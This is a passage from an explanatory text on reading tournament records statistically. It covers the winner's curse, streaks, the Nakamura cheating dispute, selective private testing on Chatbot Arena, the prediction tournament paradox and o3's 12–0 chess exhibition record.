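Finding real cycles takes many games per pair. The analyst can then compare each pair's actual score with the score predicted from the fitted strengths. If the two scores differ by more than luck would explain for many pairs, a single strength number per agent does not describe the field.

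### Alpha-Kitten

*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) includes enough games for this check. The project trained agents to play a two-player version of *Exploding Kittens*, a card game in which a player who draws the Exploding Kitten loses unless they hold a Defuse card. The 50 best saved versions played a round robin of 612,500 games, 500 for each pair. The top 20 then played a playoff with 2,000 games per pair.

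Among the top 20 agents in the first round robin, 15% of trios formed a cycle. Some of these cycles could be due to luck, since many of the agents were close. The stronger evidence is that in 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won the match with a 95% interval that excluded an even score. If the ratings had described the field correctly, luck would have produced fewer than five such pairs.

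Ananda Kumar ranked the agents with the Bradley–Terry model, which in a full round robin gives the same order as total games won, and also by matches won. All the games between two agents made up one match, so winning 52% of them counted as much as winning 70%. For 23 of the 50 agents, the two rankings differed by at least two places. The final version of agent A ranked first by games, winning 58.5% of them, but eighth by matches, because it beat weak opponents by wide margins and lost 11 of its 49 matches.

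The disagreement remained in the playoff, which had four times as many games per pair. The table shows three of the playoff agents and their results in separate games against two language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B.

| Agent | Match record | Rank by matches | Rank by games | Games won against the language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-grpo, saved after 870,000 training games | 19–0 | 1 | 1 | 92.2% |
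| A, final version | 8–11 | 9 | 2 | 86.0% |
| A-plus, saved after 870,000 training games | 4–15 | 20 | 20 | 92.8% |

The playoff winner won all 19 of its matches but only 54.5% of its games. With 2,000 games per match, a small advantage over each opponent was enough to win every match. If each match had been a single game, its chance of winning all 19 would have been at most about one in 100,000. A perfect record over long matches is good evidence that an agent is better than each of its opponents, but it does not show that the agent is much better.

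Rank among the trained agents did not predict success against the language models. The three A-plus agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff by matches won but had the three best scores against the language models. Over all 20 agents, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 by matches and −0.28 by games, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With so few agents, neither figure differs clearly from zero. The scores against the language models ranged only from 82.5% to 92.8%, and the top four were too close to separate.

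A likely reason is that A-plus spent more of its training against a fixed set of varied opponents and less against earlier versions of itself. Ananda Kumar considers this explanation consistent with the results but did not test it directly.

More games would narrow the intervals around each of these rankings but would not make the rankings agree more closely. The organiser has to decide which opponents should count, and whether a close win is worth as much as a large one. Ananda Kumar recommends publishing at least a rating, a match record and results against outside opponents, and stating which of these supports any headline claim.

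## Winners picked from many attempts

The Alpha-Kitten playoff winner was the best of 20 agents, but each played 38,000 games. If all 20 had been equally strong, the best would have won only about 50.5% of its games by luck, well below the winner's 54.5%. Most tournaments are much shorter, so luck makes up more of the top score. An agent usually comes first because it is both strong and lucky, so its score tends to overstate its strength. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

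### The best of N equal entries

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of an agent over 100 games each, and every version has a 50% chance of winning each game. The standard error of each win rate is 5 percentage points. The chance that one version's win rate is less than x standard errors above the true rate is Φ(x), the share of a normal distribution below x. The chance that all N versions are below that point is Φ(x)^N. For ten versions, this equals one half at x = 1.50, so the best win rate has an even chance of being more than 1.50 standard errors above the true rate.

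The average of the best result is slightly higher. For the best result to be x, one of the N versions must score x and the other N − 1 must score less, which gives

expected maximum = ∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x. For N = 10, the integral is 1.54, so the best of ten equal versions has an average win rate of 50 + 1.54 × 5, or 57.7%.

| Equal versions tested | Expected lead of the best, in standard errors | Its win rate over 100 games | Its win rate over 1,000 games |
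|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.8% | 50.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 61.2% | 53.6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 62.5% | 54.0% |

The first few extra versions add the most. Going from one version to ten adds 7.7 points over 100 games, but going from ten to 100 adds only another 4.8.

If the developer then plays the best version for another 100 games, it will win about 50 of them. The developer chose it for its good results, which were partly due to luck, and that luck does not carry over to new games. This fall is called regression to the mean, and it can easily be mistaken for the version becoming weaker.

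### Correcting for the selection

The simplest correction is to count every attempt, including those the developer abandoned or never published. If N equal agents each play seven games against outsiders, the chance that at least one goes 7–0 rises quickly with N. The last column shows how many games a perfect record must include to keep the chance of a lucky one below 5%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one 7–0 by luck | Perfect record needed |
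|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 5–0 |
| 10 | 7.5% | 8–0 |
| 50 | 32% | 10–0 |
| 100 | 54% | 11–0 |

The usual correction for multiple comparisons, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of attempts, so each of ten attempts must pass a 0.5% test instead of a 5% one. The same problem arises when an organiser compares every pair in a large field. Testing all 741 pairs among 39 equally strong models at the 5% level would produce about 37 false differences.

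A correction of this kind helps to decide whether the winner is better than average, but it doesn't estimate how much better. For that, an analyst can shrink each result towards the average of the field. If τ is the standard deviation of the true win rates and σ is the standard error of each result, then

estimated win rate = average + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (result − average)

Suppose the true win rates of the ten versions have a standard deviation of 3 points around 50%, and each result again has a standard error of 5 points. The best result will be about 59%. The formula multiplies the 9-point lead by 9/34, which gives an estimate of 52.4%, so 2.4 points of the lead reflect greater strength and the other 6.6 are luck. The formula assumes that strengths and errors follow normal distributions. The analyst also has to estimate τ, and can do so only roughly from ten versions.

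A Bayesian prior has the same effect on a perfect record. With the Beta(10, 10) prior used earlier for a closely matched field, an agent that goes 7–0 has an estimated win probability of 63%, so its expected number of wins in the next seven games is only 4.4.

The most reliable correction is to have the winner play new games and report only those results. This method requires no assumptions about the other entrants and no count of failed attempts. Combining the new results with the old ones removes only part of the bias. In the example of ten equal versions, the winner's combined record over 200 games would still average 53.8%.

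### Streaks

A streak is picked from the many stretches of games in one record. When two equal agents play 100 games without draws, a run of seven wins can start at many points, so the chance of at least one such run is much higher than 1 in 128, the chance that a given agent wins seven particular games.

Let f(n) be the chance that one of the agents has no run of seven wins in its first n games. For its first such run to end at game n, it must win the last seven games and lose the one before them, which has a chance of 1/256, and it must have had no such run earlier. From the eighth game on, this gives

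f(n) = f(n − 1) − f(n − 8)/256

With f(7) = 127/128 and f = 1 for fewer games, the recurrence gives f(100) = 0.68, so the agent has a run of seven or more wins in 100 games about 32% of the time. The chance that at least one of the two agents has such a run is 54%.

Rosenthal (2025) gives a coin-tossing example in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*. A fair coin tossed 12 times has a 1 in 4,096 chance of landing heads every time. But when 10,000 tosses were simulated, 69.8% of the simulations included a run of at least 12 heads.

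### Hikaru Nakamura's 45.5 out of 46

In November 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, suggested that the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura might have cheated on Chess.com. Nakamura had scored 45 wins and a draw in 46 games with three minutes per player. Kramnik wrote that some of Nakamura's results had a probability "way below one percent", according to a post quoted in *Fast Algorithm for Calculating Probability of Chess Winning Streaks* (2025).

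Kramnik also published a table of performance ratings. A performance rating is the rating at which a player's expected score would equal their actual score. In the table, Nakamura's performance rating for the streak was 3,627, against opponents with an average rating of 2,933. His usual rating was about 3,300. Nakamura replied that Kramnik had cherry-picked 46 games from more than 3,500. A performance rating from a player's best run is inflated for the same reason that the best result of N versions is.

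Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024) criticised both players in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*. They accused Kramnik of the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of the streak if Nakamura was honest with the chance that he was honest given the streak. To calculate the second, they started with the average rating gap of 366 points, which gives Nakamura an expected score of 89.2%. They treated this as his chance of winning each game and put the chance of exactly 45 wins in 46 games at 2.86%, or 1 in 35.

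Their prior was an estimate by another former world champion, Viswanathan Anand, that one online player in 10,000 cheats. They also assumed that a cheater was certain to produce the streak. The odds that Nakamura was honest are then 10,000 × 0.0286, or 286 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. If one player in 500 cheats, the probability falls to 93.5%.

The figure of 1 in 35 is too high because it uses the expected score as the chance of winning. Rosenthal modelled wins and draws separately, using 293,047 games by seven top players, and put the chance of scoring at least 45.5 in those 46 games at 1 in 521. With this figure, the Bayesian probability that Nakamura is honest is 95% under Anand's prior, but only 49% if one player in 500 cheats. The 99.6% figure therefore depends on the error in the likelihood as well as on the choice of prior.

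Both versions of the calculation also leave out how Kramnik found the streak. Maharaj and colleagues reject Nakamura's complaint about cherry-picking because, under the likelihood principle, only the probability of the observed data matters. But the observed data include the rest of Nakamura's games, and he had played 57,421 on the site in ten years, enough for 1,248 separate blocks of 46 games. If each block had a 1 in 521 chance of such a streak, there would be a 91% chance of finding at least one, even without counting overlapping blocks. An honest player with this record would very probably have such a streak somewhere, so finding one multiplies the odds of cheating by at most about 1.1.

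Rosenthal tested the whole record by simulating all 57,421 games 10,000 times, using both players' actual ratings. A streak could include one draw but no losses.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance of 45 wins in the 46 games (Maharaj and colleagues) | 1 in 35 |
| Chance of at least 45.5 points in the same games (Rosenthal) | 1 in 521 |
| Chance of Nakamura's least likely streak, 40.5 out of 41 in March 2020 (Rosenthal) | 1 in 6,943 |
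| Simulated records with a streak at least as unlikely as that one (Rosenthal) | 45% |
| Simulated records with 11 streaks at least as unlikely as the disputed one, as Nakamura had (Rosenthal) | 26% |

The most surprising feature of the record was four streaks that each had a probability of 1 in 2,437 or less. Even four streaks this unlikely occurred in 12.3% of simulations.

Kramnik objected that the analysis mixed games of different speeds and that Nakamura's own results had influenced the model. Rosenthal repeated the analysis with only the three-minute games and a model fitted without Nakamura, and the streaks became less surprising. Kramnik also asked why Magnus Carlsen, who has a higher rating, had so few long streaks. Carlsen had played only 5,104 games on the site, and his average rating lead over his opponents was 242 points, compared with Nakamura's 400.

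Rosenthal, who did the study unpaid at the request of Chess.com's chief executive, stresses that a study of streaks is not a test for cheating. A player who cheated in every game would have a high rating, which would make long streaks look normal, and one who cheated in every second game might have no long streaks at all.

The moves themselves are more direct evidence. Regan (2023), in *Have I Been Cheating at Wordle?*, compared Nakamura's moves in the 46 games with the choices of several chess engines. The agreement was 0.6 to 1.7 standard deviations above what his rating predicted, within the normal range. It fell to between −0.2 and 0.5 when Regan added the next six games against the same opponent, two of which Nakamura lost. Nakamura had played 50 to 75 Elo points above his usual level, and his opponents more than 200 points below theirs. Regan therefore argues that a realistic calculation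 should use a rating gap of 500 to 600 points, at which the streak is no longer unlikely.

*Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) proposes monitoring players' moves with a sequential test that limits the lifetime risk of a false accusation, however many games it examines. In 400 simulated runs of 46 games by a player with Nakamura's profile, the test raised no false alarms. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate for such a run is at most about 3/400, or 0.75%. This result does not show that the method catches cheats, because a test that never accused anyone would also raise no false alarms.

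### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Developers of language models can also select the best of many attempts. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry fit. By its second anniversary in 2025, it had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*.

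Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that these private tests distorted the ranking. From votes they collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. A developer could see every variant's score, release the best variant and leave the other scores unpublished. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a competing developer with its own models on the leaderboard.

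In their simulation, a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one when its developer tested several variants and published the best, while the stronger family's developer submitted only one. As an invented example, suppose the weaker family averages 1,200 points and the stronger one 1,220, and the measured scores within each have a standard deviation of 25. If each developer submits one variant, the weaker family ranks higher 29% of the time. If the weaker family's developer can instead choose the best of ten, that rises to 74%.

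Another of their simulations estimated how many points a developer could gain, but the paper reports the results inconsistently. The main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, while a summary gives about 100 points from ten. Under the formula for the expected maximum, the first gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65, so they cannot come from the same spread of scores.

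Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, so luck alone can easily produce a 17-point gap and move a model several places. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is just over two standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference as well as luck.

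### The operators' reply

The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that selection had only a small effect. In their own simulation, testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by about 11 Elo points. They also said that the bias disappears as new votes arrive, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for.

Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that Singh and colleagues simply chose the spread of scores that produced their large gains. It also distinguishes luck from real differences between variants. If one variant really is better, a test that helps the developer find it is working as intended.

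The operators' figure of 11 points is plausible. Over 3,000 votes without ties, the standard error of a score is about 6 Elo points, and the best of 50 equally strong variants would gain about 2.25 standard errors by luck, or 14 points. Ties would lower this somewhat. But the site's policy requires only 1,000 votes for a private test, though it says there are typically more. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally strong variants would gain about 22 points. That is much less than 100 points but enough to move a model several places, as the Aya-Vision experiment shows.

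The distinction between luck and real differences is also sound, but it does not make the comparison between developers fair. If Meta tests 27 variants and finds one that is better, the published model deserves its score. Another developer might have found an equally good one with 27 attempts, so the ranking is weaker evidence of which developer has the stronger family of models.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules were public. The operators pointed out that they had published a policy in March 2024, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* does describe anonymous tests of unreleased models. However, in their reply they promised to state explicitly in future that developers could test several variants. In their first statement, they had stressed that they published a score only for the model a developer released. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this missed the main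 problem, the unpublished scores of the other variants.

### What has changed on the leaderboard

In September 2025 Arena began marking some scores as preliminary, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label applies to any model that users tested anonymously before its release, and it stays until enough new votes arrive. The operators had proposed the label only for cases with more than ten variants, and only until 2,000 new votes arrived.

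Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately, and withdraw a variant before its test ends. The site has therefore not adopted the two main recommendations of Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every score and to limit each developer to a few private variants, such as three at a time.

The new label warns readers about the bias, but some of the bias remains unless the site also discards the earlier votes. If a model gained 22 points by luck over 1,000 votes and the site added 2,000 new votes, about 7 of those points would remain. The site does not state in its policy whether it keeps the old votes. In July 2026 it did recalculate the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, about three weeks after the model first appeared there. It gives no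 reason for this in the changelog.

### The prediction tournament paradox

The winner of a forecasting tournament may be a mediocre forecaster. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 300 forecasters who each gave probabilities for the same 100 events. A forecaster's score for each event was the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and the lowest total won.

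This is a sensible way to score forecasts. If p is the true probability of an event and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is the same for everyone, and the second is smallest when the forecast is exactly right, so the better of two forecasters usually wins. A forecaster who is typically off by 10 percentage points beats one who is off by 15 about 78% of the time, and one who is off by 20 about 92%.

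In the full simulation, typical errors ranged evenly from zero for the best forecaster to 30 points for the worst. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won.

The case where 100 events each have a true probability of 0.5 shows why. A perfect forecaster says 0.5 every time and scores 0.25 on each event, so the total is exactly 25 whatever the outcomes. A less accurate forecaster says 0.4 or 0.6 at random. Each of these forecasts scores 0.16 if it leans towards the actual outcome and 0.36 if it leans away, so the total averages 26, with a standard deviation of 1. This forecaster beats the perfect one when at least 56 of the 100 forecasts lean towards the actual outcome, which happens 13.6% of the time.

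More generally, a forecaster whose error is always e, in a random direction, has an average total of 25 + 100e² and a standard deviation of 10e. Small errors therefore add much more variation than they cost on average. A forecaster whose luck is z standard deviations better than average scores

25 + 100e² − 10ez

For a given z, this is lowest when e = z/20. In a field of 300, some forecasters will have luck of about 2.5 standard deviations. With that luck, an error of 0.125 gives the lowest score, about 23.4. In Aldous's field, the forecaster with that error is about the 125th most accurate.

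The most accurate forecasters can't get such a score, because they all make nearly the same predictions and get nearly the same result. Less accurate forecasters' predictions vary more, and there are so many of these forecasters that a few will err in the right direction on most events. Variation also helped the agent with good and bad days, which had more perfect records than a steady agent with the same average. In most sports, though, a mistake nearly always hurts a team's chances, and Aldous expects the best teams to remain the most likely winners.

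The paradox depends on some forecasters being nearly perfect. When Aldous raised all the errors by 15 percentage points, so that even the best forecaster was typically off by 15, the most accurate were again the most likely to win, though less often than one might expect. The model also assumes that forecasters err independently and have no general tendency to guess too high or too low. Real forecasters often rely on the same incomplete evidence, so many are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

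An organiser can check for the effect by ranking the forecasters on half of the questions and then comparing their scores on the other half. If the top forecaster on the first half was mainly lucky, most of their lead should disappear on the second. Aldous quotes a study of real tournaments in which the top performers stayed accurate for two more years, over hundreds of questions, which suggests that they had real skill. But the organisers had also put them together in elite teams, and the teamwork may have improved their forecasts.

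## A worked case: o3's 12–0 record in the 2025 Game Arena chess exhibition

Eight language models played in the chess exhibition that launched Game Arena in August 2025, a three-day knockout with four games in each match. OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, for a 12–0 record, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. o3 was very probably the strongest of the eight, but the best evidence for this is a separate ranking based on many more games.

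| Round | Match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | o3 – Kimi K2 | 4–0 |
| Quarter-final | o4-mini – DeepSeek R1 | 4–0 |
| Quarter-final | Grok 4 – Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4–0 |
| Quarter-final | Gemini 2.5 Pro – Claude Opus 4 | 4–0 |
| Semi-final | o3 – o4-mini | 4–0 |
| Semi-final | Grok 4 – Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2–2, then Grok 4 won a tiebreak game |
| Third place | Gemini 2.5 Pro – o4-mini | 3½–½ |
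| Final | o3 – Grok 4 | 4–0 |

### Could one of eight equal models have done it?

If all eight models had been equally strong and no games were drawn, each would have had a 1 in 4,096 chance of winning all 12 games. The chance that one of the eight would finish 12–0 is therefore 8/4,096, or about 0.2%.

Three of o3's 12 wins came after its matches were already decided. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* gives the format as up to four games, with the first model to reach 2.5 points going through. Three straight wins were therefore enough, but the organisers had the models play the fourth game anyway. If they had stopped each match once it was decided, o3 would have finished 9–0. If all eight models were equally strong, there would be a 1.6% chance that one of them did this.

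The 0.2% figure is good evidence that the models were not all equal. The three quarter-finals without o3, which all ended 4–0, are equally good evidence. A match between equal models has a 1 in 8 chance of being won 4–0 by one side or the other, so the chance of this happening in all three is 1 in 512, which is also 0.2%. Either the field was very unequal, or games in the same match tended to go the same way.

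### Four forfeits with one cause

A model had four attempts to make a legal move and lost the game if all four failed. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 lost all four of its games against o3 this way, none of them lasting more than eight moves. Kimi K2 followed known openings for a few moves, then misread the board or got the rules for moving pieces wrong.

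These losses counted under the rules, but they probably had a single cause. They also show little about how well o3 plays chess, because almost any model that could make eight legal moves would have won too.

o3's other wins are better evidence. One game against o4-mini ended in checkmate after 12 moves, according to Sportsermon's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Chess Exhibition Tournament Semifinals Recap*. All four games of the final ended in checkmate, after 28 to 54 moves, according to MoneyOval's *How did o3 blank Grok 4-0 in AI chess?*.

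The strength of the record depends on how many independent results it contains.

| How to count the games | o3's record | Exact lower limit for its win probability | Chance that one of eight equal models does as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every game separately | 12–0 | 74% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2's four forfeits as one result | 9–0 | 66% | 1.6% |
| Every match as one result | 3–0 | 29% | 100% |

The last row is too pessimistic, because Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied their match 2–2, so a single cause does not always decide all four games. The first row is too optimistic, partly because of the forfeits. The games may also have played out similarly, since almost all of them began with the Sicilian Defence, according to a chess column in *The Spectator*. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues saw the same preference in later models and added a separate version of their chess test to see how models handle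 other openings. If the correlation between games in a match were 0.3, four games would give about as much information as two independent ones.

### How the organisers chose the games

Before the event, Google wrote that it had selected "a sample from the matches" for the exhibition. Afterwards, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025), the organisers said they had streamed a few match-ups and run most games behind the scenes. Neither statement includes the selection method. They may have chosen only which models would meet, or picked individual games from a longer series.

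The sample is fair if they picked the games without looking at the results, but if they looked first, they could have produced almost any score. Suppose o3 had won 34 of 40 games against Grok 4 and lost the other six. Four games picked at random would give o3 a 4–0 win 51% of the time, but someone who knew the results could pick four that made the score 2–2 or 4–0 to Grok 4.

Google had no obvious reason to favour a competitor's model, and nothing suggests that it did, but a published rule for choosing the games would have settled the question.

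### The opponents o3 did not meet

o3 played only three of the other seven models. It did not meet Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek R1. The most important of these is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost its semi-final to Grok 4 only in an Armageddon game, according to Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena*. In this kind of tiebreak, a draw counts as a win for Black. Gemini 2.5 Pro then beat o4-mini in the match for third place, according to *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*.

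o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both played Grok 4 and o4-mini. Against those two opponents, o3 scored eight points out of eight and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5½, excluding the tiebreak. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2–2 tie with Grok 4 consisted of two wins each, then o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together failed to win three of their 16 games, all three of them Gemini 2.5 Pro's. That would happen 10% of the time if the two models were equally strong, so the comparison favours o3 only weakly.

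The pairings also helped o3, whose first opponent came last in the later ranking. The organisers seeded the models using preliminary test matches, according to *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025).

### The all-play-all ranking

After the exhibition, the organisers published a ranking based on games between every pair of models. It covered the eight entrants plus GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The ratings estimate each model's strength on a human scale, using games against Stockfish at weak settings.

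| Rank | Model | Estimated rating | o3's expected score against it | Met o3 in the exhibition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o3 | 1686 | – | – |
| 2 | Grok 4 | 1395 | 84% | Yes |
| 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1343 | 88% | No |
| 4 | o4-mini | 1109 | 97% | Yes |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 | 759 | Over 99% | Did not enter |
| 6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 703 | Over 99% | Did not enter |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4 | 667 | Over 99% | No |
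| 8 | DeepSeek R1 | 664 | Over 99% | No |
| 9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not given | – | No |
| 10 | Kimi K2 | Not given | – | Yes |

The top two ratings come from Chessdom, and the rest of the table from an anonymous blog post, Tontuftechies' *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025). The post is unreliable. It describes four models as tied for fifth place although their ratings span 442 points, and it gives o3 a grandmaster's rating of 2500 while stating that current models are far below expert human players. Chessdom's rating of 1686 for o3 is more believable. The two sources' ratings for Grok 4 are close, at 1395 and 1397.

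With a lead of 291 points, o3 has an expected score of 84% against Grok 4. If there are no draws, it wins four games in a row with probability 0.842^4, or about 50%, so a 4–0 final was an ordinary result for these two models.

BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* quotes the commentator Pinhata, who thought Grok 4 had seemed by far the strongest player until the semi-finals. It also reports that Grok 4 repeatedly lost its queen in the final. Grok 4 may have played unusually badly that day, but the score can be explained without assuming so.

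The ratings also give the chance of a 12–0 record. o3 would beat o4-mini 4–0 about 87% of the time and Kimi K2 4–0 about 99% of the time, and it would go 12–0 against its three opponents in about 43% of tournaments. Grok 4's chance of going 12–0 against Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 was about one in 15,000.

The ranking hardly depends on the exhibition. Even if it included the streamed games, they would be only 12 of the 360 games o3 played, 40 against each opponent.

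A later tournament with a mostly new field supports the order of the top two. In their 2026 chess ranking, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rated o3 at 1009 and Grok 4 at 773, a gap of 236 points, which gives o3 an expected score of 80% against Grok 4. But by then o3 was 316 points behind Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the evidence that it was the best applies only to the models of August 2025.

### Forty games per pair or over a hundred?

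Published accounts disagree about how many games this ranking used. Before the exhibition, Google said it planned over a hundred games per pair of models. Afterwards, the organisers gave the number as "40+", according to Chessdom. Tontuftechies also reports 40 games per pair, 20 with each colour, and Game Arena used 40 in its later chess rankings. The best estimate is therefore 40 per pair, or 1,800 games among ten models, compared with at least 4,500 under Google's plan.

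With either 40 or 100 games, o3 stays in first place and is clearly stronger than Grok 4. Around an expected score of 84%, the 95% margin is about 11 percentage points with 40 games and seven with 100.

Second place is less certain. Grok 4's 52-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro gives it an expected score of 57% in games between them. To show from those games that it is stronger, Grok 4 would have to score more than 65% over 40 games, or about 60% over 100. Neither number of games would reliably separate them, so their semi-final tiebreak is unsurprising.

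### The February 2026 poker bracket

Six months later, Game Arena held another knockout alongside a full ranking. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the top eight models on the poker leaderboard played a two-player no-limit Texas hold'em bracket from 2 to 4 February 2026. The organisers planned to release the final leaderboard on the last day, but Kelly's announcement came out on the first, so it does not show whether the bracket winner also led the leaderboard.

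A bracket win by a model other than GPT-5.2, the clear winner of the full poker ranking, would be weak evidence against that ranking in any case. If GPT-5.2 had a 60% chance of winning each match, it would win a three-round bracket only 22% of the time. At 70%, it would win 34% of the time, and it would need about an 80% chance per match to win the bracket more often than not.

Another set of poker results shows how often a short event can miss the best model. In *Poker Arena*, seven models played 50 sessions of 1,000 hands, and the model that won the most chips overall finished first in only 14 sessions.

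The February programme also included a chess match between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, the top two on the chess leaderboard. Their ratings of 1325 and 1297 imply an expected score of 54% for Gemini 3 Pro. If no games were drawn, it would win a four-game match 37% of the time, lose 26% of the time and otherwise tie. The result of a match this close would be little better than a coin toss, whereas o3's 4–0 win over Grok 4 is at least consistent with a large gap in the ranking.

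### A checklist for judging a tournament record

1. Calculate how often at least one entrant would achieve the record if they were all equal. Count the whole field and any unpublished attempts.
2. Find out how the games ended. Count repeated failures with the same cause as one result, and check whether the games shared an opening or other starting conditions.
3. Ask who chose the published games, and whether they knew the results when they chose.
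4. List the strong entrants that the winner did not meet, and compare results against common opponents.
5. Look for a ranking in which every agent played every other. Use the number of games actually played, not the number planned, and check the margin of error. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, for example, gives one version of Grok 4.3 an interval of 581 to 1,581 after two games.
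6. Use the ratings to calculate how likely the record was, both for the winner and for its closest rival.
7. Limit the claim to the game, rules, field and date that the results cover.
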